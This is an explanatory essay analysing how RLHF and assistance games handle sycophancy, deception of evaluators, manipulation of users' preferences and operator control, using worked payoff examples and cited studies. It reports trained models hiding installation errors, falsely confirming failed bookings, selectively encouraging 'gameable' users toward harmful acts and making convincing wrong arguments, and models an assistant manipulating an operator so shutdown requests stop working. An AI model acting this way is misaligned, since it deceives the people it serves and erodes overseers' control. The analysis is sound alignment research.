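Suppose someone asks an assistance solver to review a short story. The solver assigns an 80% probability to their wanting an accurate review and a 20% probability to their wanting encouragement.

| | User wants accuracy (80%) | User wants encouragement (20%) | Value on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest review | 1 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| Flattering review | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

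Suppose that users of both kinds approve of an honest review 50% of the time and of a flattering one 80% of the time. If RLHF uses approval as the reward, flattery scores 0.3 higher, the same gap that raised flattery from 20% to 83% in the earlier calculation. The assistance solver does not use the approval rates. It gives the honest review because that review is worth 0.84 and the flattering one 0.20.

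However, honesty matters in the game only insofar as it serves the user's goal. With these values, the solver switches to flattery once it assigns a probability above 56% to the user wanting encouragement. If a user who wants encouragement is about to spend their savings on publishing a weak story, a flattering review is still sycophantic, and the solver avoids it only if $\theta$ also covers the user's money.

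Now suppose the solver's human model is wrong. The assistant can see that the user once gave a thumbs-up to a flattering review from another assistant. It assumes that people who want accuracy approve of flattery only 10% of the time and that people who want encouragement approve of it 90% of the time. Its belief that this user wants encouragement becomes

$$\frac{0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.1}\approx0.69$$

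and flattery is now worth 0.69 against 0.45 for honesty. But both kinds of user actually approve of flattery 80% of the time, so the thumbs-up reveals nothing about which kind this is. With the correct model, the belief stays at 20% and the assistant stays honest.

People who want the truth may still accept praise they don't deserve, because they enjoy it or can't tell that it's undeserved. A designer could easily make the mistake of assuming they would reject it. As with the programmer who kept declining tests, more ratings alone would not correct the error.

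The assistant could correct this error by asking the user what they want. If asking reduces the reward by 0.1, as in the earlier examples, and the user answers truthfully, asking is worth 0.9, which is more than flattery is worth after one thumbs-up. After two, the assistant is 95% sure that the user wants encouragement, so it flatters without asking. It now behaves like the assistant trained by RLHF, but a developer could make it honest again by correcting its model of the user, without changing the reward.

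Information about a user can make current assistants more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a paragraph describing the user just before a message that invited undeserved agreement. The description increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points and a range of 0.3 (Claude 4.6 Opus) to 21.4 (GPT-4o Mini). A description of somebody else made little difference. The users were synthetic, so the figures don't show how often this happens in practice. An assistance solver would also use the description, because it is evidence about the user's goal. A user who writes fiction as a hobby may well want a gentler review, but the hobby has no bearing on whether the plot makes sense.

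### Rating advice after its consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) is the closest thing to a test of scoring by outcome. Someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the paper's method, shows the evaluator a simulation of the advice's consequences before they rate it. As in an assistance game, the user has preferences that the assistant doesn't know, and the aim is to improve what happens to the user after the conversation.

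The main experiment used a shopping assistant that could see the features and prices of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customer, who had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chose whether to buy. The customer rated the assistant immediately in one condition, and in the other only after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. The assistant's claims did not affect this outcome, so a false claim about a television's resolution could not improve it.

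Liang and colleagues also scored the usefulness of the advice. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,000 for a television when the cheapest suitable one cost $800 scored 0.8. As training on immediate ratings continued, the simulated customers became more satisfied while the usefulness of the advice fell below zero.

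A study with 200 people then compared assistants trained in the two ways.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People's rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People's rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the advice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally before they learned the outcome, so immediate ratings could not have identified the better one. This is strong evidence that the timing of feedback can cause harm even when evaluators are sincere.

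The study provides weaker evidence about sycophancy. The assistant trained on immediate ratings invented product features, which is closer to misleading an evaluator than to agreeing with a user. The researchers also ran a standard sycophancy benchmark, on which lower scores are better. The original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate ratings scored 0.700, and the model trained on hindsight ratings scored 0.667. These differences are small, but it is encouraging that training on hindsight ratings lowered the score even though the training used only shopping conversations.

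RLHS also stops short of an assistance game, because the reward is still an evaluator's rating. Hindsight makes the rating better informed. In the short-story example, suppose a magazine rejects the story, and the approval of flattery among users who wanted accuracy falls from 80% to 20%. Average approval of flattery is then

$$0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.8=0.32$$

which is below the 50% for honesty, so RLHF would now train the assistant to be honest. But this works only if there is an outcome to see. If the story stays in a drawer, or the user wanted agreement with a political opinion, later ratings will probably be much like earlier ones. A judge that knew the user wanted accuracy could mark the flattering review down without waiting for a rejection.

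### The ideal solver and the trained policy

An ideal assistance solver would avoid most of the sycophancy that people complain about. It gains nothing from approval itself, and its correct human model lets it recognise when approval is uninformative. It would give a user's claim weight in proportion to how likely the user is to be right, and it would keep a correct answer when an objection contained no new information. It would still flatter people whose goals really favour flattery. Whether that is a failure depends on what $\theta$ includes, and an ideal solver can't correct a goal that leaves out the user's longer-term interests.

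A trained assistance policy would start with whatever the model had learned from pretraining and any earlier fine-tuning. Sharma and colleagues argue that a reward model which strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out of Claude 2, so a good judge could presumably remove much of the sycophancy learned earlier. The choice of judge made a large difference in one of their tests. They instructed a model to agree with users' misconceptions, had it write 4,096 answers about each one, and used a judge to select the best. On the hardest misconceptions, the selected answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time when the judge was Claude 2's reward model, and about 25% of the time when it was a perfect judge that always preferred the truth. Even the perfect judge could select only from the model's answers, and for some misconceptions apparently none of them was truthful.

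The instructions given to a language model acting as judge can encourage flattery by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading instructions for 20 desirable qualities, such as empathy and supportiveness, which they had chosen because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. For social harmony, the judge was instructed to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model on each set of instructions, and another on instructions that favoured the opposite quality. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in the models trained for the desirable qualities and 36.9% in those trained for the opposites. The difference was modest, but it appeared in all 20 pairs and grew as training continued. In an assistance game, a task description that asked for "supportive feedback on a story"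 could have the same effect.

The simulated user could also lead to sycophancy. If simulated users have the full task description and object only when the assistant is wrong, giving in is always right during training. Suppose real users object to 10% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, and the assistant is right 80% of the time. Then 40% of the answers they object to are correct, and an assistant that always gives in will abandon all of these correct answers. To prevent this, developers would have to simulate users who are sometimes confidently mistaken, and use a judge that penalises the assistant for agreeing with their mistakes.

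Developers could also reduce sycophancy within RLHF. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty that the developer subtracts from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. In the story example, the penalty would be 0.3, which cancels the advantage of flattery. But this only stops RLHF from adding to the sycophancy the model already had, and the detector that applies the penalty has to identify when the user is wrong. An assistance-game judge needs the same information to tell an accurate review from a flattering one. It also has the user's goal, which helps most when the facts aren't in dispute and the question is whether this person wants to hear them.

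No published experiment has compared RLHF with a full assistance game on sycophancy. A trained assistance policy would most likely flatter users less about business plans, code and purchases, where a judge can check whether the advice worked. There is much less reason to expect an improvement on poems and personal disputes, because the judge could favor agreeable answers just as the evaluator in RLHF does.

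## Misleading the people who judge the work

An assistant can earn a good rating for bad work because the evaluator can't see what is wrong with it. The problem is growing because assistants now search the web, run programs and make bookings, and users see little of that work. RLHF rewards the assistant for how the visible part looks, while an assistance game rewards it for what actually happened. But even an ideal assistance solver sometimes has a reason to keep information from the user.

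### Rewarding what the evaluator can see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF teaches when evaluators see only part of what an assistant did. The evaluator in their model knows exactly what they want. They look at some evidence, such as a log file, consider what might have happened, and prefer the record that they expect to be more valuable. With enough comparisons, a standard reward model learns

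$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\mid O(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

where $s$ is everything that happened, $O(s)$ is the part the evaluator sees, $B$ is the probability the evaluator gives to each possible explanation $s'$, and $G$ is the true value. Training then favours whatever looks best on average.

In the main example, an assistant installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point, and may then try to install CUDA. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, and a failure hidden this way subtracts one more point. Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time. When the log mentions only the driver, the evaluator thinks the assistant is as likely to have skipped CUDA as to have hidden a failure.

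| What the assistant does after installing the driver | True value | Value as it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries to install CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and suppresses errors | 3 | 4.5 |

A visible failure gives a total of −4. A hidden failure gives −5, but the evaluator averages that with the total for the harmless explanation and gets −2. RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which occurs when a policy makes evaluators overestimate its results by more than the best policy would, and therefore looks better to them. In this example, the incentive disappears if the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a missing message means a hidden failure.

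Suspicion can cause a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop after the driver. Trying to install CUDA is worth −2.5 on average, but to an evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure, stopping appears to be worth −4.4. RLHF then teaches the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, which means giving up real value so that evaluators underestimate the work less. They compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked instead of discussing what to do next.

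When evaluators have a limited view but the same events always produce the same evidence, any policy that is best under RLHF but not truly best must show at least one of these two faults, compared with a truly best policy that RLHF ranks lower. The result also holds for DPO.

Developers could try to correct for what evaluators can't see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small cases where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy. They gave the learning algorithm the simulated evaluator's exact beliefs, and it found the best policy in three cases, although they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth case, shown in the table, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal only an average value for the two kinds of success. A reward model can fit every choice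 and still overvalue successes where errors were suppressed. More comparisons would not fix this. An ideal assistance solver with only these comparisons would face the same ambiguity, but it could ask the user about it.

### More convincing, but no more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the effect in real people. They trained two models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long texts by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's evaluations of such arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because programmers in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests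 of their own.

The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge whether the models' answers were correct. The judges had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments. The "before" figures are for the same models before reinforcement learning.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
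|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. Before RLHF, the question-answering model sometimes contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence, which readers noticed. Afterwards, it made up plausible statistics and gave internally consistent arguments for the wrong answer. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on testing them. In one case, a program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program for the same problem.

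These figures need a large caveat. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that training had cut each text to about 480 tokens (pieces of words), though the average text had about 5,000. According to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened texts lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received none of the text, so it could not assess whether an answer was correct. Under these conditions the model could not learn to answer correctly, and when Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, it gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

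They then reran the version with the general reward, using a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full texts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the shortened texts, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains most of the difference in accuracy, but some of the original result depended on other details.

The critique has gaps too. The critics did not repeat the study with human evaluators or the training with the task-specific reward. They examined the programming experiment only briefly, finding that training had also cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't check everything either. Their evaluators had the full text, but only three minutes, which is far too little time to read it.

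The original figures are therefore poor evidence of how much commercial RLHF misleads people. But together the two studies fit Lang and colleagues' theory well, because a reward model without access to the text rewarded plausible arguments, while one with access rewarded correct answers. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and Carroll had already co-led an experiment in which a model acted on that incentive.

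### Learning which users to mislead

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes that experiment, which trained models on ratings from users instead of separate evaluators. The researchers started with a small Llama model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers trained it over several rounds on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They used a method related to RLHF that learns directly from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

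In one set of tasks, a user asked the assistant to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error. Within a few rounds, the assistant was telling them that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

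In another set of experiments, people told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. The researchers made some users "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded encouragement, while the rest rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the gameable users' descriptions did not call them gullible.

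A calculation shows why a small minority of gameable users is enough. Suppose these users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and good advice 30% of the time, while other users approve of encouragement 10% of the time and good advice 80% of the time.

| What the assistant does | Approval across all users |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 79.0% |
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Encourages only gameable users | 80.2% |

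The assistant gets the most reward by encouraging only the gameable users, and the other 98% of conversations give it no reason to stop. A developer who watched the average would see a rise of 1.2 points and probably welcome it. Standard tests wouldn't reveal the problem either. When 2% of users were gameable, Williams and colleagues found no difference between the trained model and the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

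Adding ordinary safety data did little to fix the problem, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But with this filter, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from making them, which the filter was less likely to catch.

The researchers simulated all of these users and decided how they would react. The experiment therefore shows what training does with such feedback, but not how common it is. Paid evaluators should also be harder to target, since an assistant usually knows nothing about the individual who will rate its answer. It can still learn what works on evaluators in general.

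### Scoring the booking instead of the rating

Now suppose the booking assistant is an ideal assistance solver and the user's hidden goal is a ticket to New York. Falsely confirming the booking and talking the user out of the trip are both worth nothing, because neither gets the user a ticket. Reporting the error is worth something, because the user can then try another airline. The solver therefore reports it, even if the user responds with a thumbs-down. This also prevents the subtler behaviour that got past the filter, because the reward depends on whether the user gets a ticket, not on whether the conversation looks harmful.

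The same logic explains why the best assistant switched logging on in the earlier example of Emmons and colleagues. The result doesn't depend on the installation working exactly half the time. If it works with probability $q$, the pair's expected payoff with the log is $q$. Without the log, the human can skip the experiment and get 0, or run it blind and expect $3q-2$. Both are less than $q$ unless success or failure is certain. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant knows nothing that the human doesn't, there is always a best pair of strategies in which the assistant never withholds information.

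In an extra experiment that comes close to testing this with trained models, Wen and colleagues trained their models on whether the answer was correct, instead of on a stand-in for human judgement. Accuracy rose, and the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose much less than it had after RLHF. When evaluators judged programs, their confidence also became a better guide to whether they were right. When they judged answers to questions, only the answer had earned reward in training, so the models' arguments became unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure.

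This experiment was not an assistance game, because no goal was hidden from the model, and the shortened texts may have affected its results too. But it suggests that rewarding the outcome removes much of the model's incentive to persuade. It also shows that the goal has to include everything the user needs. If the user needs to understand the answer, training with a judge that scores only the answer will not teach the assistant to explain it.

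### When withholding information helps the user

An ideal solver gains nothing by inflating its rating, but it may still withhold information from the user. Emmons and colleagues define an action as observation interference if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the human more information. They treat one signal as at least as informative as another if someone could produce the second from the first without knowing what really happened, for example by deleting lines from a log. They found three reasons for an ideal solver to interfere.

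First, hiding something can be a way to communicate. Suppose a user asks for a list of CUDA versions. Six are available, but only two work with the user's other software. The assistant can see which two, but it can influence the user only by removing versions from the list. A user who picks at random from the full list gets a working version a third of the time. If the assistant hides the four incompatible versions, every choice works.

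The assistant may also interfere to learn what the user wants. In a second example, a user chooses between two computers on a shared system, and the assistant must later choose one for them. The user cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics processors or ordinary ones, and a little about the brand of ordinary processor. Both computers in the first choice have ordinary processors, so if the assistant describes them honestly, the user's choice shows only which brand they prefer. If the assistant falsely labels one as a graphics machine, the choice shows which type of processor they prefer, which matters for the assistant's later choice.

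Suppose getting the right type later is worth 1, getting the right brand now is worth 0.1, and a guess is right half the time. The honest display is worth 0.1 + 0.5, or 0.6. The false display is worth 0.05 + 1, or 1.05, because the user gets a random brand now but the right type later. Asking is worth 1.1 minus the penalty for asking. With the penalty of 0.1 used in the earlier examples, asking is worth 1.0, so the solver would choose the false display.

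People's mistakes are the remaining reason. In a third example, a user has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual says which setting is better and by how much. A summary says only which is better, so the user values that setting at 4, the average. The user follows the noisy choice rule from the work of Jeon and colleagues, in which mistakes are more likely when the options seem close in value. With $\beta=1$, the average results are

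$$\text{summary:}\quad \frac{4}{1+e^{-4}}\approx3.93$$

$$\text{manual:}\quad \frac12\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-1}}+\frac{7}{1+e^{-7}}\right)\approx3.86$$

With the summary, the user picks the wrong setting 1.8% of the time. With the manual, the user almost never picks wrongly when 7 is at stake, but does so 27% of the time when only 1 is at stake. The assistant does better by giving the summary.

The summary's advantage is small and depends on how error-prone the user is. With $\beta=0.5$, which describes a less reliable user, the manual is worth more than the summary (3.71 against 3.52). Such a user makes more mistakes of every kind, so knowing when a choice is important helps them. An assistant that wrongly assumed $\beta=1$ would withhold the manual from the people who needed it. The formula also leaves out the manual's length, although Emmons and colleagues introduce the example by saying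 that people are more likely to misread a long manual.

They also simulated a choice among five products, each with a value equal to the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human saw the first number for every product. The assistant saw the second number for some products and could hide products from the human. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, in effect making the choice itself. If the assistant knew the second number for two products, hiding four raised the average value of the chosen product from 1.0 to about 1.2. When the human chose more reliably, hiding that many products destroyed more information than it conveyed.

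Emmons and colleagues also prove when each reason disappears.

| Reason to interfere | What removes it | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant knows something the user doesn't | The assistant can send the user messages | Messages are free and unlimited, and the user understands them |
| The assistant needs to learn the user's preferences | Both can send each other messages | The same, in both directions |
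| The user makes mistakes | The user plays optimally | The assistant knows nothing that the user doesn't |

A chat assistant can send messages, so the first two reasons should be weaker for it than in these examples. But reading and answering messages takes time, and people misunderstand them. Messages also don't solve the problem of mistakes, which can give the assistant a reason to interfere even when neither side has private information.

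Interference can also be judged by the assistant's whole policy, which the user is assumed to know, instead of by single actions. A user who knows that the assistant hides only incompatible versions learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. Another theorem shows that, by this standard, at least one best pair of strategies involves no interference. But that pair may rely on strange conventions. In the computer example, the user could choose the first machine to signal a preference for graphics processors, regardless of which brand they liked. Real users would not do this unless told to.

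### Whether the user would object

Removing incompatible versions from a list doesn't make the assistant's work look better than it is, so it differs from hiding an error to get a better rating. The false label on the computer is harder to excuse. Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still have accurate, though less certain, beliefs. Few users know their assistant's policy, so most would believe the label. Lang and colleagues adopt a definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth. The false label meets this definition, even though it helps the user.

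One way to distinguish these cases is by whether the benefit would survive if the assistant told the user what it was doing. The assistant could say that it had removed four incompatible versions, or link to the manual it had summarized, and the list and the summary would still help. But a user who knew that the label was false would choose by brand, so the assistant would learn nothing about the preference it was trying to learn. A false booking confirmation would also lose its benefit once the user knew the truth.

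An ideal solver would avoid the false label if the hidden goal included not being lied to. With the numbers above, asking would become the better choice if the user valued honesty at more than 0.05. Most people probably do, but a designer who listed only types and brands of processor would have left honesty out.

It is also hard to tell from the outside whether an assistant is withholding something for the user's benefit. When Williams and colleagues had their trained models write out their reasoning, the models almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. A mistaken assistant could sincerely give the same justification. For example, the assistant that wrongly concluded that a programmer wanted only a quick prototype might leave out a security warning as clutter. The programmer wouldn't know the warning was missing, so this mistake would be harder to correct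 than an unwanted offer to write tests. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could tell users when they are withholding something and let them override that decision.

### What the judge can see

For a trained assistance policy, Laidlaw and colleagues rely on a judge that knows the task and is as capable as the assistant. Such a judge could still be fooled. In Lang and colleagues' model, the evaluator knows the goal perfectly, but RLHF still teaches the assistant to hide errors because the evaluator doesn't know what happened, and a task description doesn't supply that information.

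Suppose the judge reads only the conversation. It gives a score of 1 for a booking it believes went through, 0 for a lie it catches, and 0.3 for an honest error report. If it catches lies with probability $d$, a lie scores $1-d$ on average, so lying scores higher than honesty unless the judge catches at least 70% of lies. A fallible judge can therefore restore the incentive to lie that the assistance game was supposed to remove. Making the judge as capable as the assistant wouldn't help if the only evidence of the failure were in a tool's output that the judge never received.

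Developers can fix this gap more easily in simulation than with real users. The simulator produced the booking error, so developers can show it to the judge, along with every command the assistant ran. They could also show these records to the evaluators in RLHF. Chandna and colleagues similarly gave their reward model the full text, and the same training method then taught the model being trained to answer correctly. Much of the benefit people expect from assistance games on this failure may come from a better-informed judge, which developers could have without hiding a goal from the assistant. The hidden goal helps when the evaluator can see all the work but misunderstands what the user wanted, as with a correct summary of the wrong part of a contract.

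Neither design deals well with work that a judge can't check even with a complete record. If an assistant writes a review of two hundred medical studies, the record shows which studies the assistant opened, but a judge would have to read them to find out whether the review describes them fairly. A judge that reads only the review would reward it for sounding right.

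## Influencing what the human wants

In the standard assistance game, $\theta$ is set at the start and never changes. Real users change their minds, sometimes because of what an assistant tells them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell and Dragan co-wrote, gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. The assistant then has to choose between her earlier wishes and her current ones. The choice is harder if the assistant caused the change, perhaps by soothing her worries about her health because a relaxed Alice is easier to satisfy. She might end up content with something that would have horrified her at the start.

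This leaves a gap in the definition of an ideal assistance solver. The solver must include the user's true goal among those it considers, but Alice has had two goals. A correct human model would predict how she will change but would not determine which of her goals matters.

### A goal that can move

Carroll and colleagues use a model in which the assistant's actions can change the person as well as the world. They call it a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. Its transition rule gives the probability of the next situation and the next $\theta$ together:

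$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

Here $\theta$ covers everything that affects how the person judges an action, including beliefs and moods. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function, so two versions of a person can score the same action differently. The designer therefore has to decide which version's score counts at each step. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best for every version the person could become.

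In their simplest example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob scores being shown a conspiracy theory at −100, while Bob the conspiracy theorist scores it at +100. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 to both and that there are ten steps. If Bob scores each step as he is at that moment, showing him conspiracy theories every time earns

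$$-100+9\times100=800$$

The system breaks even after two steps and comes out ahead after three.

Under this rule, each Bob judges the steps he lives through, which looks like a fair compromise, but the system controls how many steps each of them gets. If it converts Bob at the first step, the conspiracy theorist judges nine of the ten steps. The designer could instead fix the weights in advance. With equal weights, the two Bobs' judgments cancel out exactly, so any small difference between the weights decides the outcome.

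The same numbers could describe someone who dreads exercise, comes to love it with encouragement, and gives it up when the encouragement stops. Many people would want the assistant to encourage them. Carroll and colleagues also find that telling a different story about the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable, so a designer can't always determine from the mathematics alone which version of the person the assistant should serve.

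### Eight ways to choose

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows what each would do if Bob started as his ordinary self.

| Whose judgement counts | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The current self at each step | Converted, given at least three steps | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The final self, for every step | Converted, even in one step | Ignores all earlier objections |
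| The initial self, for every step | Left alone | Can trap people in their old preferences |
| The selves he would have had without the system | Left alone | Can't help people change for the better |
| The current self, with no influence allowed | Left alone | Often permits only inaction |
| The current self, looking one step ahead | Left alone | Misses later costs and limits what the system can do |
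| One self that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Someone has to decide which self is correct |
| Every possible self, each of whom must do at least as well as under inaction | Left alone | Often permits only inaction |

A system that serves a person's initial self gets no credit for making that person easier to please. But if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, and if he later recovers by chance, it will convert him back. Asking him again from time to time might not help, because if he is still a conspiracy theorist, he would ask for the same thing.

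Serving the initial self's goals can also require changing the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet and remain one, even though the later Derek scores each step at −10. Derek would also keep his ambition without the assistant, so serving the selves he would have had in that case gives the same result.

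The proposal in the table's final row, by Carroll and colleagues, allows influence if no version of the person would be worse off than if the system did nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, it selects one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making another worse off. A language tutor might pass, because the pupil could consider the lessons worthwhile both before and after taking them. In Bob's case, though, the only policy that passes is doing nothing.

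These examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real people. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the designer knows the reward function of every version of the person and how the system would change that person. Choosing an objective would therefore still be hard even if nobody had to infer anyone's goals. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

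### What a written goal protects

The method of Laidlaw and colleagues in effect trains the assistant to serve what the user wanted at the start, because the judge uses a task description written before the conversation begins. The assistant therefore gets no reward for persuading the simulated user to want something easier.

But the same rule can penalise an assistant for respecting a sensible change of mind. Suppose a tenant wants a stern letter about a broken boiler, then learns during the conversation that the landlord has already booked a plumber. The tenant now wants a thank-you note. A judge that follows the original description would score the stern letter higher. If simulated users never change their minds, the assistant also gets no practice recognising when real users have changed theirs.

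Developers could avoid this particular mistake by describing the goal more fully, as a stern letter only if the landlord had done nothing. The goal would then stay fixed while the facts changed. That doesn't work for Bob, because his values change.

An assistant that assumes a person's goal is fixed can also become wrong about what that person originally wanted, which is what it was supposed to serve. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that Bob wants conspiracy theories, and shows him one by mistake. He then asks for three more. If people who want conspiracy theories ask for another one 90% of the time, and other people do so 10% of the time, the assistant's belief that Bob wanted them all along rises to 97%. Because its model of Bob is fixed, it misses that showing him the first one may have changed what he wants.

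### Changing what the human reports

An assistant can influence what a person says they want without changing their goals. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes an operator who wants one of two plans or wants the assistant to shut down, with equal probability. The assistant chooses whether to manipulate the operator, hears what they say they want, and then acts. If the assistant doesn't manipulate the operator, they report their wishes accurately.

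Manipulation shifts the operator's request in one of two directions, and the assistant may be wrong about which. In the first, an operator who wants a shutdown asks for plan 1, one who wants plan 1 asks for plan 2, and one who wants plan 2 asks for a shutdown. In the second, the requests shift the opposite way. An assistant that knows the direction can work out what the operator wants.

Carrying out the right plan is worth 1, carrying out the wrong one is worth −1, and shutting down is worth 0. If the assistant has manipulated the operator, carrying out any plan is worth slightly more. In an assistance game this bonus has to benefit the operator, who might, for example, save time by answering a leading question. The average results are:

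| What the assistant does | Value to the operator |
|---|---|
| Doesn't manipulate, and does what the operator says | 2/3 |
| Manipulates, with the right account of the distortion | Slightly more than 2/3 |
| Manipulates, with the wrong account | About −2/3 |
| Always shuts down | 0 |

The assistant with the wrong account corrects the report in the wrong direction. It carries out the wrong plan two thirds of the time. The rest of the time it shuts down, even though the operator wanted a plan. The operator would have been better off if the assistant had always shut down.

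The size of the bonus determines how sure the assistant must be before it manipulates. With a bonus of 0.1, manipulation gains about 0.07 if the assistant's account is right and loses about 1.27 if it is wrong, so a solver that considers both accounts would manipulate only if it were more than 95% sure. The version in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) prints a payoff formula with a bonus of 1, which gives 4/3 if the account is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a mistaken assistant would do no worse than shutting down. The stated loss of 2/3 requires a bonus close to zero, and then only an assistant almost certain of its account would have reason to manipulate.

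An ideal solver would know how manipulation distorts the operator's report, so it would manipulate, and the operator would gain slightly. But the operator would lose control of the assistant, which would no longer do what they say. If the first account is true, the assistant would carry out plan 2 when asked to shut down, so an operator who had resisted the manipulation and really wanted a shutdown could not get one by asking. By contrast, the honest policy yields 2/3 whichever account is true.

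### Keeping the human from acting

An assistant rewarded only for its own actions can also gain by stopping people from acting. Laidlaw and colleagues warned of this when they rewarded their Minecraft assistant that way. Suppose a player would place 70 correct blocks and the assistant 30. If the assistant fenced the player in, it could place 60 blocks alone. The shared reward would fall from 100 to 60, but the reward for the assistant's own blocks would double. A writing assistant rewarded for its share of the finished text would have a similar incentive to persuade users that they write badly.

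Sharing the reward removes this incentive, because it no longer matters who places a correct block. But an assistant might still gain by stopping a player who made more mistakes than correct moves. If only 40% of the player's blocks were correct, each attempt would lose 0.2 points on average. The shared reward would protect the player's freedom to build only if $\theta$ included some value for that freedom.

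### Preserving the user's options

Empowerment makes the human's influence over the future the assistant's objective. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* compares such an assistant to a parent who helps a child to make choices that matter instead of deciding what the child should become. It measures empowerment as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\,I(a_t^H;s^+\mid s_t)\right]$$

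where $s^+$ is a state at a random later time. The term $I$, called mutual information, measures how much the human's present action reveals about that later state. If a person is equally likely to take any of four actions, and each leads to a different future, $I$ is 2 bits. If the assistant makes all four lead to the same future, it is zero. An assistant trained this way would gain nothing by fencing off a player or getting a user to approve of its work.

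However, the measure depends on what people do as well as on what they could do. If a person takes the first action 97% of the time and each of the other three 1% of the time, $I$ is only 0.24 bits, although all four futures are still available. An assistant with a single user could therefore raise its score by making a decided user less sure. This would be less of a problem across many users with different goals, because their actions would vary.

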